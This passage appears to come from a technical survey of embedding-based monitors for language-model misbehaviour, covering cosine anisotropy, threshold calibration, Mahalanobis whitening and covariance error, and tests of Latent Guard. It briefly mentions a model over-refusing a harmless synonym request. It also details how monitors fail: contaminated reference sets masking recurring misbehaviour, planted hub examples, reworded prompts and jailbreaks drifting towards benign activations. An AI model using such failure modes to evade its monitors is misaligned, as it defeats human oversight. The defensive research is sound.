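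Parupudi then compared cosine similarity with 18 other ways of scoring pairs of sentences, using human labels on seven datasets. On the ten encoders whose largest coordinate held less than 1 per cent of the variance, including E5-large, cosine scores had an average rank correlation of 0.602 with the labels, and the best alternative added only 0.001. On the other nine, the average was 0.324, and the best alternative, often one based on ranks, added 0.055. Across encoders, this gain had a correlation of 0.95 with the largest coordinate's share of variance and 0.69 with the mean cosine. GPT-2, an extreme case, widens the gap between these two correlations, but the pattern fits the arithmetic above, in which dominant coordinates damage rankings more than a shared mean does.

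Internal activations of newer models also have large means. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the vectors of each vocabulary token and measures how far these averages lie from their overall mean. In the deeper layers of Google's Gemma-2, this distance is 0.6 to 0.7 times the length of the overall mean, which implies a mean cosine of about 0.7 by the formula above. The same calculation gives 0.61 for the early and middle layers of GPT-2, close to the value that Ethayarajh measured directly. Anisotropy varies widely between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares six large language models and finds that the embedding space of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, is about 60 times as anisotropic as that of the next most anisotropic model.

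### Why thresholds don't transfer

Changing the input format can change the mean cosine, even with the same encoder. In *Fusion Embedding*, Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, which was trained on chat-formatted inputs with the task instruction and the content in separate turns. When they supplied the instruction and a caption as plain text, random captions had a mean cosine of 0.946. With the chat format, the mean fell to 0.640 on one collection of captions and 0.612 on a larger one. They conclude that much of the anisotropy, at least in this model, came from using it in a way that didn't match its training.

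A cosine of 0.8 would be unusually low for a pair in the plain format and unusually high for one in the chat format. If a software update changed the format of new queries but not of the stored reference vectors, the monitor would also be comparing vectors from different distributions, which could cause many false alarms.

The average cosine also depends on the type of text. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) reports means between 0.933 and 0.973 for DeBERTa across different types of input. A pair with a cosine of 0.95 would therefore be more similar than average for one type and less similar than average for another.

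Some encoders also accept a task prompt, and changing the prompt alters how variance is distributed across dimensions. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, embedded the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts with different prompts. For gte-Qwen2, IsoScore was 0.005 with classification prompts and about 0.08 with prompts for retrieval or sentence similarity.

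A cosine threshold is valid only for the encoder, layer, pooling method, prompt and input format used to set it. If any of these changes, the monitor's builders need to embed the reference set again and choose a new threshold from held-out normal cases.

### Scores that rank well but mislead

*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared the cosine scores of six common encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. All six encoders ranked the pairs about equally well. But among the pairs each encoder scored near 0.8, the average human rating was 0.763 for one encoder and 0.189 for another.

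The proposed remedy converts each encoder's cosines to the scale of the human ratings without changing the embeddings. Tacheny tried three conversions, all of which preserve the order of the scores. The most flexible is isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. It sorts the training pairs by cosine, and wherever a pair's human rating is lower than the one before it, it replaces both ratings with their average. It repeats this until no decreases remain. For example, ratings of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9 become 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9.

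Tacheny fitted a separate function for each encoder on 5,749 other pairs. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between score and human rating after grouping pairs with similar scores. Precision is the share of pairs scoring at least 0.8 that people also rated at least 0.8. Arrows show the change from raw cosine to isotonic regression.

| Encoder | Rank correlation with people | Pairs with raw cosine of at least 0.8 | Calibration error | Precision at 0.8 |
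|---|---|---|---|---|
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% | 0.087 → 0.014 | 67.2% → 78.9% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% | 0.084 → 0.026 | 63.9% → 85.0% |
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 0.042 → 0.039 | 73.4% → 80.6% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 0.220 → 0.022 | 52.3% → 83.1% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 0.354 → 0.013 | 29.6% → 85.9% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 0.359 → 0.022 | 29.0% → 82.6% |

The encoder with the best ranking, e5-base, had almost the worst calibration. After calibration, all six encoders could share a threshold of 0.8 with similar precision. They still disagreed on some pairs because any two encoders put between 8 and 15 per cent of comparisons in opposite orders, which no order-preserving function can correct.

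The calibrated values did not carry over to two datasets with different sentences and rating instructions. On one, SICK-R, isotonic regression raised the calibration error of all-mpnet from 0.041 to 0.107. Scores from the six encoders were still comparable with one another because they were all off in the same direction.

This kind of calibration makes a monitor's scores easier to read but doesn't improve detection, because it keeps them in the same order apart from some new ties. It also requires human ratings of sentence similarity, which is not the same as similarity between normal and misbehaving sessions. Conformal p-values put scores from different encoders on a common scale using only held-out normal cases, so they are usually more practical.

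### When anisotropy is useful

Some researchers think that uneven use of directions helps models. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) found that making representations less isotropic improved performance across a broad range of tasks and models. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) provides evidence that some language models store what they need for a task in a single dimension. One possible reason, argued in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024), is that vectors in tight clusters can't also be spread evenly. That paper concludes that more of the published evidence favours isotropy, but that the vast majority of it relies on improper measures.

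*Learning What to Forget* (2026) studies a case closer to monitoring, the embeddings of toxic and safe text from a fine-tuned version of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, but 28 principal components account for 90 per cent of the power to tell the two kinds of text apart. Tsukagoshi and Sasano likewise found that gte-Qwen2's highly anisotropic classification embeddings lost little accuracy when cut from 3,584 coordinates to 8.

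These findings are compatible with the evidence that anisotropy distorts similarity scores. The classification results come from classifiers trained on labelled examples, which can learn to use the helpful directions and ignore the rest. A distance score is computed without labels, so it weights each direction according to its variance. That weighting helps if misbehaviour lies along a dominant direction. In the example with one coordinate of variance 100, the monitor would catch a shift of 5 standard deviations in that coordinate about 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for a shift of the same number of standard deviations when all 768 coordinates had equal variance.

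Parupudi's results also suggest that dominant directions are more useful in some encoders than in others. Removing the ten leading directions raised the rank correlation between cosine scores and human labels from 0.324 to 0.417 on the nine encoders with a dominant coordinate, but lowered it by 0.014 on the other ten. Even in the first group, a direction that interferes with judging similarity could still reveal a particular kind of misbehaviour, and normal examples alone aren't enough to determine whether it does.

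## Mahalanobis distance and whitening

Euclidean distance gives the most weight to the directions in which normal cases vary most. Mahalanobis distance removes this weighting by measuring each deviation relative to the normal spread in the same direction, but that spread has to be estimated from reference data. Errors in the estimate can separate one group of harmless cases from another or hide real anomalies.

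### Length after whitening

Let $\mu$ be the mean of the reference distribution and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix, which holds the covariance of every pair of coordinates. The matrix has $d$ perpendicular eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_d$, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the data along $v_i$. If every eigenvalue is positive, whitening turns a query $q$ into

$$w = \Sigma^{-1/2}(q - \mu).$$

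This subtracts the mean and divides the component along each $v_i$ by its standard deviation, $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. The covariance of the whitened reference data is $\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2} = I$, so every direction has variance 1. The squared length of the whitened query is

$$\lVert w \rVert^2 = (q-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (q-\mu) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\left(v_i \cdot (q-\mu)\right)^2}{\lambda_i},$$

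which is the squared Mahalanobis distance from $q$ to $\mu$. For normal queries it averages $d$, because each direction contributes 1 on average.

Dividing by a small eigenvalue enlarges the contribution of a direction that had little effect on Euclidean distance. A displacement of 1 adds 0.01 to the score along a direction with variance 100, but 10,000 along a direction with variance 0.0001.

In the earlier example with one dominant coordinate, the Euclidean score caught hardly any of the cases in which misbehaviour shifted each of the other 767 coordinates by half a standard deviation. Mahalanobis distance catches about 98 per cent of them at the same 1 per cent false-alarm rate. But when misbehaviour shifts the dominant coordinate by 5 standard deviations, Mahalanobis distance catches only about 5 per cent of cases, compared with about 99 per cent for the Euclidean score. Whitening makes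 the score less sensitive to the few high-variance directions and more sensitive to the many low-variance ones, so it helps only if the misbehaviour appears in the low-variance directions.

### Separation created by fitting

The builders of a monitor don't know $\Sigma$, so they estimate it from $n$ reference vectors. Suppose they have 1,000 vectors with 768 independent standard normal coordinates. With the usual sample covariance, which divides by $n-1$, the average squared distance of the fitted vectors from their own mean is exactly

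$$\frac{(n-1)\,d}{n} \approx 767.$$

This holds for any data with an invertible sample covariance. For fresh vectors from the same normal distribution, the expected squared distance is

$$\frac{n+1}{n} \cdot \frac{n-1}{n-d-2} \cdot d \approx 3{,}340.$$

The gap arises because 1,000 vectors are too few to measure the variance accurately in 768 dimensions. By chance, they hardly vary in some directions. The eigenvalues of the sample covariance run from about 0.015 to 3.5, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. Whitening therefore multiplies squared deviations along the narrowest direction by about 65. The vectors used to fit the covariance still get ordinary distances because they barely deviate in that direction, but fresh vectors deviate there as much as anywhere else, so their distances are inflated.

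No fitted vector can have a squared distance above $(n-1)^2/n = 998$, while the squared distances of fresh vectors have a mean of 3,340 and a standard deviation of about 360. A test that took its normal cases from the fitting data and its misbehaving cases from new sessions would therefore have an AUROC of practically 1, even if all the new sessions were harmless.

A larger reference set shrinks the gap slowly. With 10,000 vectors, the fitted vectors have an average squared distance of 768 and fresh ones 832. The AUROC for separating these two harmless groups is still about 0.86, and a threshold that flags 1 per cent of the fitted vectors flags about 27 per cent of fresh ones.

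The simplest remedy is to fit the covariance on one set of normal cases and use others to set the threshold and test the monitor. All the test scores are then inflated in the same way, so the false separation disappears. But the covariance estimate is still noisy. When misbehaviour shifts every coordinate by half a standard deviation, the catch rate at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is about 98 per cent with the true covariance and about 40 per cent with one fitted to 1,000 vectors.

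Covariance shrinkage reduces the noise itself. It mixes the sample covariance $S$ with a matrix that has the same average variance in every direction:

$$S_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,S + \alpha\,\bar{\lambda}\,I,$$

where $\bar{\lambda}$ is the mean eigenvalue of $S$ and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, no eigenvalue can fall below a tenth of the average. In the example, fitted vectors then average about 670 and fresh ones about 1,670, and the monitor catches roughly 80 per cent of the misbehaving cases. The example favours shrinkage because the true variances really are equal. If a direction has a genuinely tiny variance, shrinkage also weakens the monitor's response to deviations along it.

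Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much small samples worsen detection on text. They fine-tuned the encoder RoBERTa, whose vectors have 768 coordinates, on 60 examples, five of each kind of request that a chatbot should recognize. They then used Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean to detect requests of other kinds. When they estimated the covariance from the same 60 examples, AUROC was 0.85. When they estimated the covariance from about 30,000 examples, without training the encoder further, AUROC was 0.99. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples.

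With fewer examples than coordinates, some eigenvalues are exactly zero and the covariance has no inverse. The usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, ignores those directions. Sixty examples span at most 59 directions around their mean, so the score is blind to deviations in all the others. Shrinkage with $\alpha = 0.1$ makes the matrix invertible, and Talur and colleagues found that it helped most when examples were scarcest:

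| Dataset | Examples used for the covariance | AUROC, sample covariance | AUROC, with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad classes | 15 | 0.714 | 0.949 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 0.766 | 0.902 |
| ROSTD, all classes | 60 | 0.851 | 0.944 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 0.943 | 0.948 |
| CLINC150 | 1,500 | 0.961 | 0.961 |

The Ledoit–Wolf method, which chooses $\alpha$ from the data, gave almost the same results.

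### Testing whitened embeddings against artificial data

If whitened embeddings followed a standard normal distribution, their squared length would give the probability density of each input as well as a ranking:

$$-\log f(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

Betser and colleagues proposed this use for CLIP, an encoder that places images and captions in one space, partly because each of its whitened coordinates looks normally distributed on its own. In *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) reproduced most of the published figures on 5,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes from COCO, a standard dataset. They also found that the embeddings are far from normally distributed when all the coordinates are considered together.

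The length of a vector of 768 independent standard normal coordinates averages 27.7, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Betser and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 3.94 for images, yet their table listed a theoretical value of 3.96. Ahnouch and Elaachak traced the agreement to the formula $\sqrt{d - m^2}$, which gives 0.71 if $m$ is the theoretical mean length and the published 3.96 if $m$ is the measured mean. Whitening data with their own covariance forces the average squared length to equal $d$, so using the measured mean makes the formula return the measured standard deviation for any data. The same identity fixed the average of the fitted vectors at 767 in the example above.

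The tests on single coordinates were also too weak. When Ahnouch and Elaachak split the 5,000 images into groups of 250, as in the original study, 98.7 per cent of the tests on image coordinates found no departure from normality. When they tested all 5,000 together, only 26.4 per cent of coordinates passed, compared with 96.4 per cent for normal data.

To separate real structure from fitting error, they made two artificial copies of each dataset with the same mean and covariance. One was Gaussian. The other, the spherical copy, combined the real data's distribution of whitened lengths with uniformly random directions. They estimated the covariance from one half of each dataset, used it to whiten the other half, and repeated this for five random splits.

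| Measurement | Real data | Gaussian copy | Spherical copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of whitened length, images | 5.99 | 1.02 | 4.78 |
| Standard deviation of whitened length, captions | 8.09 | 1.01 | 6.39 |
| Correlation of length with alignment to the leading direction, images | −0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same correlation, captions | −0.27 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

Fitting a covariance to 2,500 vectors should give the Gaussian copy a value of about 1.02 instead of 0.71, so fitting error explains only a small part of the spread in the real data. The spherical copy varies almost as much as the real data, but its lengths, unlike the real ones, don't depend on direction.

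Results were similar for all six encoders tested on the images: four CLIP versions, SigLIP (which uses a different image-text training objective) and DINOv2 (which learns from images alone). Whitened lengths varied 5.9 to 7.6 times as much as in the matched Gaussian data.

### Why whitened lengths vary so much

Ahnouch and Elaachak explain the spread by how whitening changes the leading directions' share of the average squared length around the mean. Let $k$ be the effective rank. Before whitening, the share of the $k$ leading directions is $\sum_{i \leq k}\lambda_i / \sum_i \lambda_i$. Whitening gives every direction variance 1, so their share becomes $k/d$.

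| Encoder and data | Coordinates | Leading directions ($k$) | Their share before whitening | Their share after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, images | 768 | 95 | 66% | 12% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, captions | 768 | 67 | 69% | 9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, images | 512 | 68 | 67% | 13% |
| SigLIP, images | 768 | 73 | 66% | 10% |
| DINOv2, images | 768 | 205 | 69% | 27% |

Whitened length therefore mostly measures the remaining directions, called the tail. The tail coordinates tend to be large or small together, so their total is less stable than it would be if they varied independently. When Ahnouch and Elaachak split the tail of the CLIP ViT-L/14 image embeddings into two halves, the squared lengths of the halves had a correlation of 0.76, compared with −0.08 in Gaussian data.

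They model this with a scale $s$ that differs between inputs and multiplies the variance of the whole tail. If $s$ has mean 1 and variance $V$, and the tail has $m$ directions, the variance of its squared length is

$$1 + V\left(1 + \frac{m}{2}\right)$$

times the Gaussian value. For the CLIP ViT-L/14 images, $m$ is 673, so a $V$ of only 0.123 multiplies the variance by about 42. Each coordinate on its own still looks almost normal, which is why tests of single coordinates missed the effect.

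Whitened length appears to reflect how unusual an input is. For each of the six encoders, it had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.93 with the average cosine distance to an image's 20 nearest neighbours. The encoders also ranked the images similarly, with an average correlation of 0.62, while the size of the compressed image file was almost unrelated to whitened length. Whitened length is therefore a reasonable measure of novelty for a monitor, but rare but harmless work would also get a high score.

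### Which directions carry the signal

Ahnouch and Elaachak then tested outlier detection with two encoders. They fitted the covariance to 2,500 images from one collection, either COCO or CIFAR-100 (small pictures of 100 kinds of object). They scored other images from the same collection against images from five different collections. These are the average AUROCs:

| Score | CLIP, COCO normal | CLIP, CIFAR-100 normal | DINOv2, COCO normal | DINOv2, CIFAR-100 normal |
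|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.895 | 0.947 | 0.974 | 0.907 |
| Tail directions only | 0.896 | 0.949 | 0.973 | 0.916 |
| Leading directions only | 0.414 | 0.801 | 0.167 | 0.212 |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine | 0.688 | 0.895 | 0.957 | 0.939 |

The tail reproduces the full score to within 0.01, so the low-variance directions carry almost all the signal that Mahalanobis distance uses. Ahnouch and Elaachak also conclude that the leading directions carry no signal, but the table contradicts this. Those directions alone reach 0.801 in one setting. With DINOv2 they are well below 0.5 because outliers lie closer to the mean in those directions than normal images do. A detector could use that pattern, but a score that only rises with distance treats closeness to the mean as evidence of normality.

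The finding has precedents. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) examines an image classifier with 512-dimensional vectors. Classification was 94.1 per cent accurate using only the first nine principal components, the directions of highest variance, and 20.5 per cent accurate using only the other 503. Yet anomalous inputs varied more than normal ones along those 503 low-variance directions. A direction that barely helps to separate the normal classes can therefore still help to identify an input that belongs to none of them.

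The pattern does not hold for every model. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, recomputed the score for a range of image models using only the first or only the last directions. For one vision transformer, the last directions gave the best detection. Some other models came close to their best results with only a few of the first directions, while others needed most of the directions.

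Dropping the lowest-variance directions can even help. In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) keep only the leading directions that together hold 95 or 99 per cent of the variance around the class means. They argue that the encoder hardly uses the rest for the task and that whitening would magnify the noise in them. They tested three CLIP-type encoders on four image datasets, with similar and dissimilar outliers, and their shortened score beat both Euclidean and full Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. With dissimilar outliers and ImageNet as the normal data, AUROC rose from 0.77–0.86 to 0.82–0.91. On the other three datasets, the gains over full Mahalanobis distance were about 0.01 or less.

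These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tail in the September 2026 study holds about a third of the variance, while Bolluyt and Comaniciu discard only the last 1 to 5 per cent. Much of the useful signal could lie between those cutoffs, in directions with modest but measurable variance. Full Mahalanobis distance also beat Euclidean distance in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other, so whitening helped a lot on these images.

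### Good rankings and bad thresholds

A monitor that takes its threshold from the Gaussian model would raise far too many alarms. Ahnouch and Elaachak calculated how many normal CLIP embeddings would exceed thresholds meant to flag a fixed share:

| Intended false-alarm rate | Images, Gaussian threshold | Captions, Gaussian threshold | Images, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.3% | 38.4% | 10.1% |
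| 5% | 35.8% | 36.5% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 31.2% | 33.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 26.5% | 29.3% | 0.1% |

Tightening the Gaussian threshold from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent barely helps. Lengths vary so little under the Gaussian model that the two thresholds are very close together, while the real lengths are spread far beyond both.

Recalibration replaces the Gaussian distribution of lengths with the measured one. If $p_R$ is the density of the lengths and the directions are evenly spread, the probability at length $r$ is spread over a sphere whose area grows like $r^{d-1}$, so

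$$-\log f(w) = -\log p_R(r) + (d-1)\log r + \text{constant}.$$

We only need to estimate $p_R$, which is one-dimensional. Over the range of lengths in the study, the corrected score still increases with $r$, so recalibration changes the threshold but not the ranking or the AUROC. A conformal p-value computed from held-out normal cases also corrects the threshold, and it doesn't require a density model.

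The recalibrated rates are averages and apply to inputs that follow the measured distribution. Ahnouch and Elaachak found that a single threshold with a nominal rate of 1 per cent flagged 3.65 per cent of images whose embeddings pointed away from the leading direction and none of those whose embeddings aligned with it. If two kinds of ordinary work differed in the same way, one kind could cause nearly all of a monitor's false alarms.

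A correct threshold also can't remove the overlap between normal cases and outliers. In the setting with the highest AUROC, 0.974, a threshold set to flag 1 per cent of normal cases caught only 61 per cent of outliers. Allowing 5 per cent to be flagged raised this to 87 per cent. The outliers were images from entirely different collections, so misbehaviour that resembles normal work would probably be harder to catch.

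### What length normalization changes

Vectors with unusual lengths can distort the covariance used for whitening. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied this in image classifiers. They measured the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, using one covariance shared by all classes. If each class were normally distributed, its vectors would have nearly equal lengths. But in SwinV2-B, one of the models that detected outliers poorly, lengths varied widely within and between classes.

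Short vectors then got low anomaly scores whether or not the images were normal, and many outliers had short vectors. A covariance fitted to vectors of very different lengths allows a lot of variation in the directions of the class means, so a vector near the origin has a small Mahalanobis distance to them. Its components in the other directions are also small. Even plain black or other single-colour images could pass as normal, because they activate the network weakly and produce short vectors.

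Mahalanobis++ divides every reference vector and every query by its length,

$$\hat{q} = \frac{q}{\lVert q \rVert},$$

and only then estimates the means and covariance. The order matters. Dividing by length after whitening would make every whitened vector equally long and so erase its Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean.

Müller and Hein found that normalization cut SwinV2-B's miss rate from 58.2 to 31.3 per cent on NINCO, a set of outlier images that researchers had checked to exclude normal ones. Across 44 models and five sets of outliers, the average miss rate fell from 42.5 to 34.9 per cent. All these rates used thresholds that flagged 5 per cent of normal images. SwinV2-B had also failed 10 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images by missing more than 10 per cent of them, and it passed all 17 after normalization. Three models got worse, but two of them came from a training recipe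 that already produced vectors of consistent length, so normalization had little to correct.

Ahnouch and Elaachak found that Mahalanobis++ doesn't remove the shared scale in the tail. On normal images, scores with and without normalization correlated at 0.99, and the two halves of the tail remained as strongly correlated as before. Normalization raised AUROC from 0.907 to 0.954 with DINOv2 and CIFAR-100, where the outliers' embeddings differed in raw length from those of normal images, but lowered it from 0.895 to 0.853 with CLIP and COCO. They tested only two encoders this way, but the results suggest that normalization helps mainly when differences in length distort the covariance.

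Janiak and colleagues vary the degree of normalization by dividing each vector by $\lVert q \rVert^\beta$, so $\beta = 0$ leaves it unchanged and $\beta = 1$ gives Mahalanobis++. The best value varied widely between models and sets of outliers, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. On 12 transformer models, the average miss rate at 5 per cent false alarms was 37.2 per cent with $\beta = 0$, 36.0 per cent with $\beta = 1$ and 35.3 per cent when they chose $\beta$ for each model from the geometry of its normal data. Full normalization is therefore a sensible default for such models, but it may not help a particular monitor.

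### Anomalies in the fitting data

Anomalies that slip into the reference set can hide themselves by increasing the variance along the direction in which they deviate. Suppose normal cases have variance 1 in some direction, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the fitting data consists of anomalies displaced by $a$ along it. The fitted mean moves by $\varepsilon a$ and the fitted variance becomes $1 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)a^2$. An anomaly's contribution to the squared distance is then

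$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 a^2}{1 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)a^2} < \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

If 1 per cent of the data used to estimate the mean and covariance are anomalies shifted in the same direction, the shift can add at most 99 to their squared Mahalanobis distance, however large it is. A shift of $a = 20$ standard deviations adds 79 instead of 400. In 768 dimensions, the squared distances of normal cases have a standard deviation of about 39, so the anomalies stand out by two standard deviations instead of ten. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the monitor then catches about a third of them instead of practically all. Failures that recur in the same form are the hardest to detect, because every case inflates the estimated variance in the same direction.

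*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) reports that whitening made anomalies harder to detect in a set of bird photographs. The set had 1,259 images, nearly all of sparrows, with 15 anomalies from other families, such as pelicans and hummingbirds. The image encoder ResNet-18 turned each image into a 512-dimensional vector. Diop's detector projects the vectors onto many directions and looks for points that lie unusually far out along any of them. It sets the normal range using medians, which a few anomalies barely affect. Whitening the vectors first, using the covariance of all 1,259 images, anomalies included, reduced AUROC from 0.980 to 0.882. When each coordinate had already been scaled to unit variance, whitening reduced AUROC from 0.989 to 0.881.

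Diop attributes the drop to whitening that suppresses the anomalies' directions, which fits the calculation above. But the experiment doesn't include a covariance fitted to sparrows alone, so it can't separate contamination from other effects of whitening. Fitting a 512-dimensional covariance to 1,259 images and then scoring the same images also introduces the sampling error described earlier. With only 15 anomalies, moving one from the top of the ranking to the middle lowers AUROC by about 0.03, so three such changes could account for the whole difference.

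Held-out scoring doesn't solve this problem. A new case of the same misbehaviour deviates along the direction whose variance the earlier cases inflated, so it also gets a low score. The monitor's builders need to remove cases of misbehaviour from the data before fitting, or use a covariance estimate that gives less weight to outliers.

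## Evidence from monitors of language models

Tests of embedding monitors usually report how well a score separates normal cases from misbehaving ones, but they rarely measure the geometry behind the score. So when a monitor fails, it is often unclear whether the distances between embeddings were misleading or the embeddings lacked the relevant information.

### No direct measurement of hubness

No published study seems to have measured hubness in a monitor of language-model behaviour. The closest studies measured it in other uses of embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues counted hubs in next-token prediction and among text fragments, and Salvy and colleagues counted them in embeddings used to evaluate generated images and audio. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) looks for hubs in retrieval systems, where an attacker can plant a document that matches thousands of unrelated queries. An attacker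 who could add examples to a monitor's reference set might similarly make misbehaviour look normal.

Nearest-neighbour monitors would be the natural place to measure hubness. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) describes one that compares a prompt's activations at several layers with a bank of 50 safe and unsafe prompts, then combines the result with a score from text embeddings. In an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, Xu used nearest neighbours to distinguish harmful requests that the small model Llama-3.2-1B accepted from those it refused. The detector had an AUROC of 0.960, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds, was only 0.587.

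A large gap between AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve doesn't require a geometric explanation. If scores are normally distributed and only 2 per cent of cases are positive, an AUROC of 0.96 corresponds to an area of about 0.57 under the precision-recall curve.

### A cosine monitor that ranks worse than word counts

The most detailed test of a cosine-based monitor comes from Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They studied Latent Guard, which uses a model's activations to judge whether a prompt is harmful. At each layer $\ell$, it takes one token's vector and computes its cosine similarity to the average vector of harmful examples, $a_\ell$, and to the average vector of harmless ones, $b_\ell$. The score is the average difference over all $n$ layers:

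$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell} (a_\ell - b_\ell).$$

The original version reads the last token of the user's request and flags the prompt if $s(x) \geq 0$. It computes its averages from 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered.

Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard on 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On new prompts from the same sources as the training data, every activation-based monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998. They then tried 2,248 prompts with misleading wording. Some were harmful requests in slang or with a respectable-sounding justification, and others were harmless requests that used alarming words or were written like jailbreaks. Latent Guard's median AUROC fell to 0.62 on these prompts. A classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 0.75 and scored higher than Latent Guard in all 15 models.

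The word-count classifier was trained on 2,000 examples per class, but using the same examples for Latent Guard raised its AUROC only to 0.65. The table compares methods on the reworded prompts. For the last column, Mishra and colleagues set each method's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5 per cent.

| Method | Median AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
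|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24% |
| Latent Guard, standardized coordinates and later layers | 0.70 | 30% |
| Word counts | 0.75 | 24% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 0.79 | 33% |
| Linear classifier on activations | 0.81 | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 0.81 | 40% |
| The model's own refusal | – | 32% |

All but the last two rows use 2,000 training examples per class.

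Geometry is a plausible cause of Latent Guard's poor ranking. The linear classifier did much better with activations from the same token, so those activations contained the needed information. When the classifier was trained on only 100 examples per class, its learned direction was almost identical to the line between the class averages. Any difference from Latent Guard with that much training data therefore came from the choice of layer and how the score was computed. The linear classifier standardizes each coordinate, while Latent Guard uses raw cosines, which a few dominant coordinates can determine.

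But the standardized version of Latent Guard also drops the first quarter of the layers, so either change could explain its higher AUROC. Persuasive framing still lowered the standardized version's AUROC in all 15 models. The linear classifier overcame this problem, but only with 2,000 labelled examples per class.

### A signal that copies the model's refusal

Latent Guard detected more harmful prompts when Mishra and colleagues moved it to the last token before the model's reply. With the original 200 training examples, it caught 44 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. However, its score at this position mostly measures whether the model is about to refuse.

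To show this, they took pairs of models and looked only at prompts that one model refused and the other answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which model $A$'s score predicts $A$'s refusals on those prompts, and let $\pi_{BA}$ be the same for model $B$. They then computed

$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

If both models' scores depended on the text in exactly the same way, the two AUROCs would add up to 1 and $\Pi_{AB}$ would be zero. A positive value means the scores follow each model's own decisions. On a separate set of 1,048 prompts, the median $\Pi_{AB}$ was 0.04 for scores taken at the end of the request and 0.23 for scores taken just before the reply. It was 0.45 when the score was the model's own probability of starting with a refusal phrase.

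Some of the extra detections came from near-refusals. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. Of 135 audited replies to harmful prompts that this rule counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the others were partial, sanitized or differently worded refusals.

Latent Guard's score also reproduced the model's mistakes. Gemma-3-12B refused a harmless request for synonyms because the request used the word "murder" figuratively, and Latent Guard flagged it too. Of the 750 persuasively framed harmful prompts, 568 got an answer from Qwen3-8B and were not flagged at either Latent Guard position or by Llama Guard 3.

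The score separates refused prompts from answered ones well, rather than harmful prompts from harmless ones, so geometry is not the main explanation here. Scores built to detect refusal caught about as many harmful prompts as this one did, between 40 and 45 per cent. A linear classifier trained on prompts labelled by harm got worse with more examples. With 100 examples per class, it typically caught 8 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the model's refusals did, and with 2,000 it caught 2.5 points fewer.

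### Jailbreaks that drift towards normal prompts

A jailbreak that gets past a model's refusal can end up close to normal prompts in the model's activations. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked the nearest neighbours of prompts from layer to layer. In their main example, jailbreaks were closer to openly malicious requests around layers 16 to 20, then moved towards benign prompts after about layer 22. A monitor that measured distance from normal behaviour only in the last layers could therefore give these jailbreaks normal scores.

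Zhang and colleagues show this movement but don't test whether hubs or dominant directions contribute to it. The results on refusal suggest a simpler explanation, that deep layers may place successful jailbreaks near benign prompts because the model is about to answer both. Mishra and colleagues found that the model's upcoming decision began to influence the score about 40 to 50 per cent of the way through the layers.

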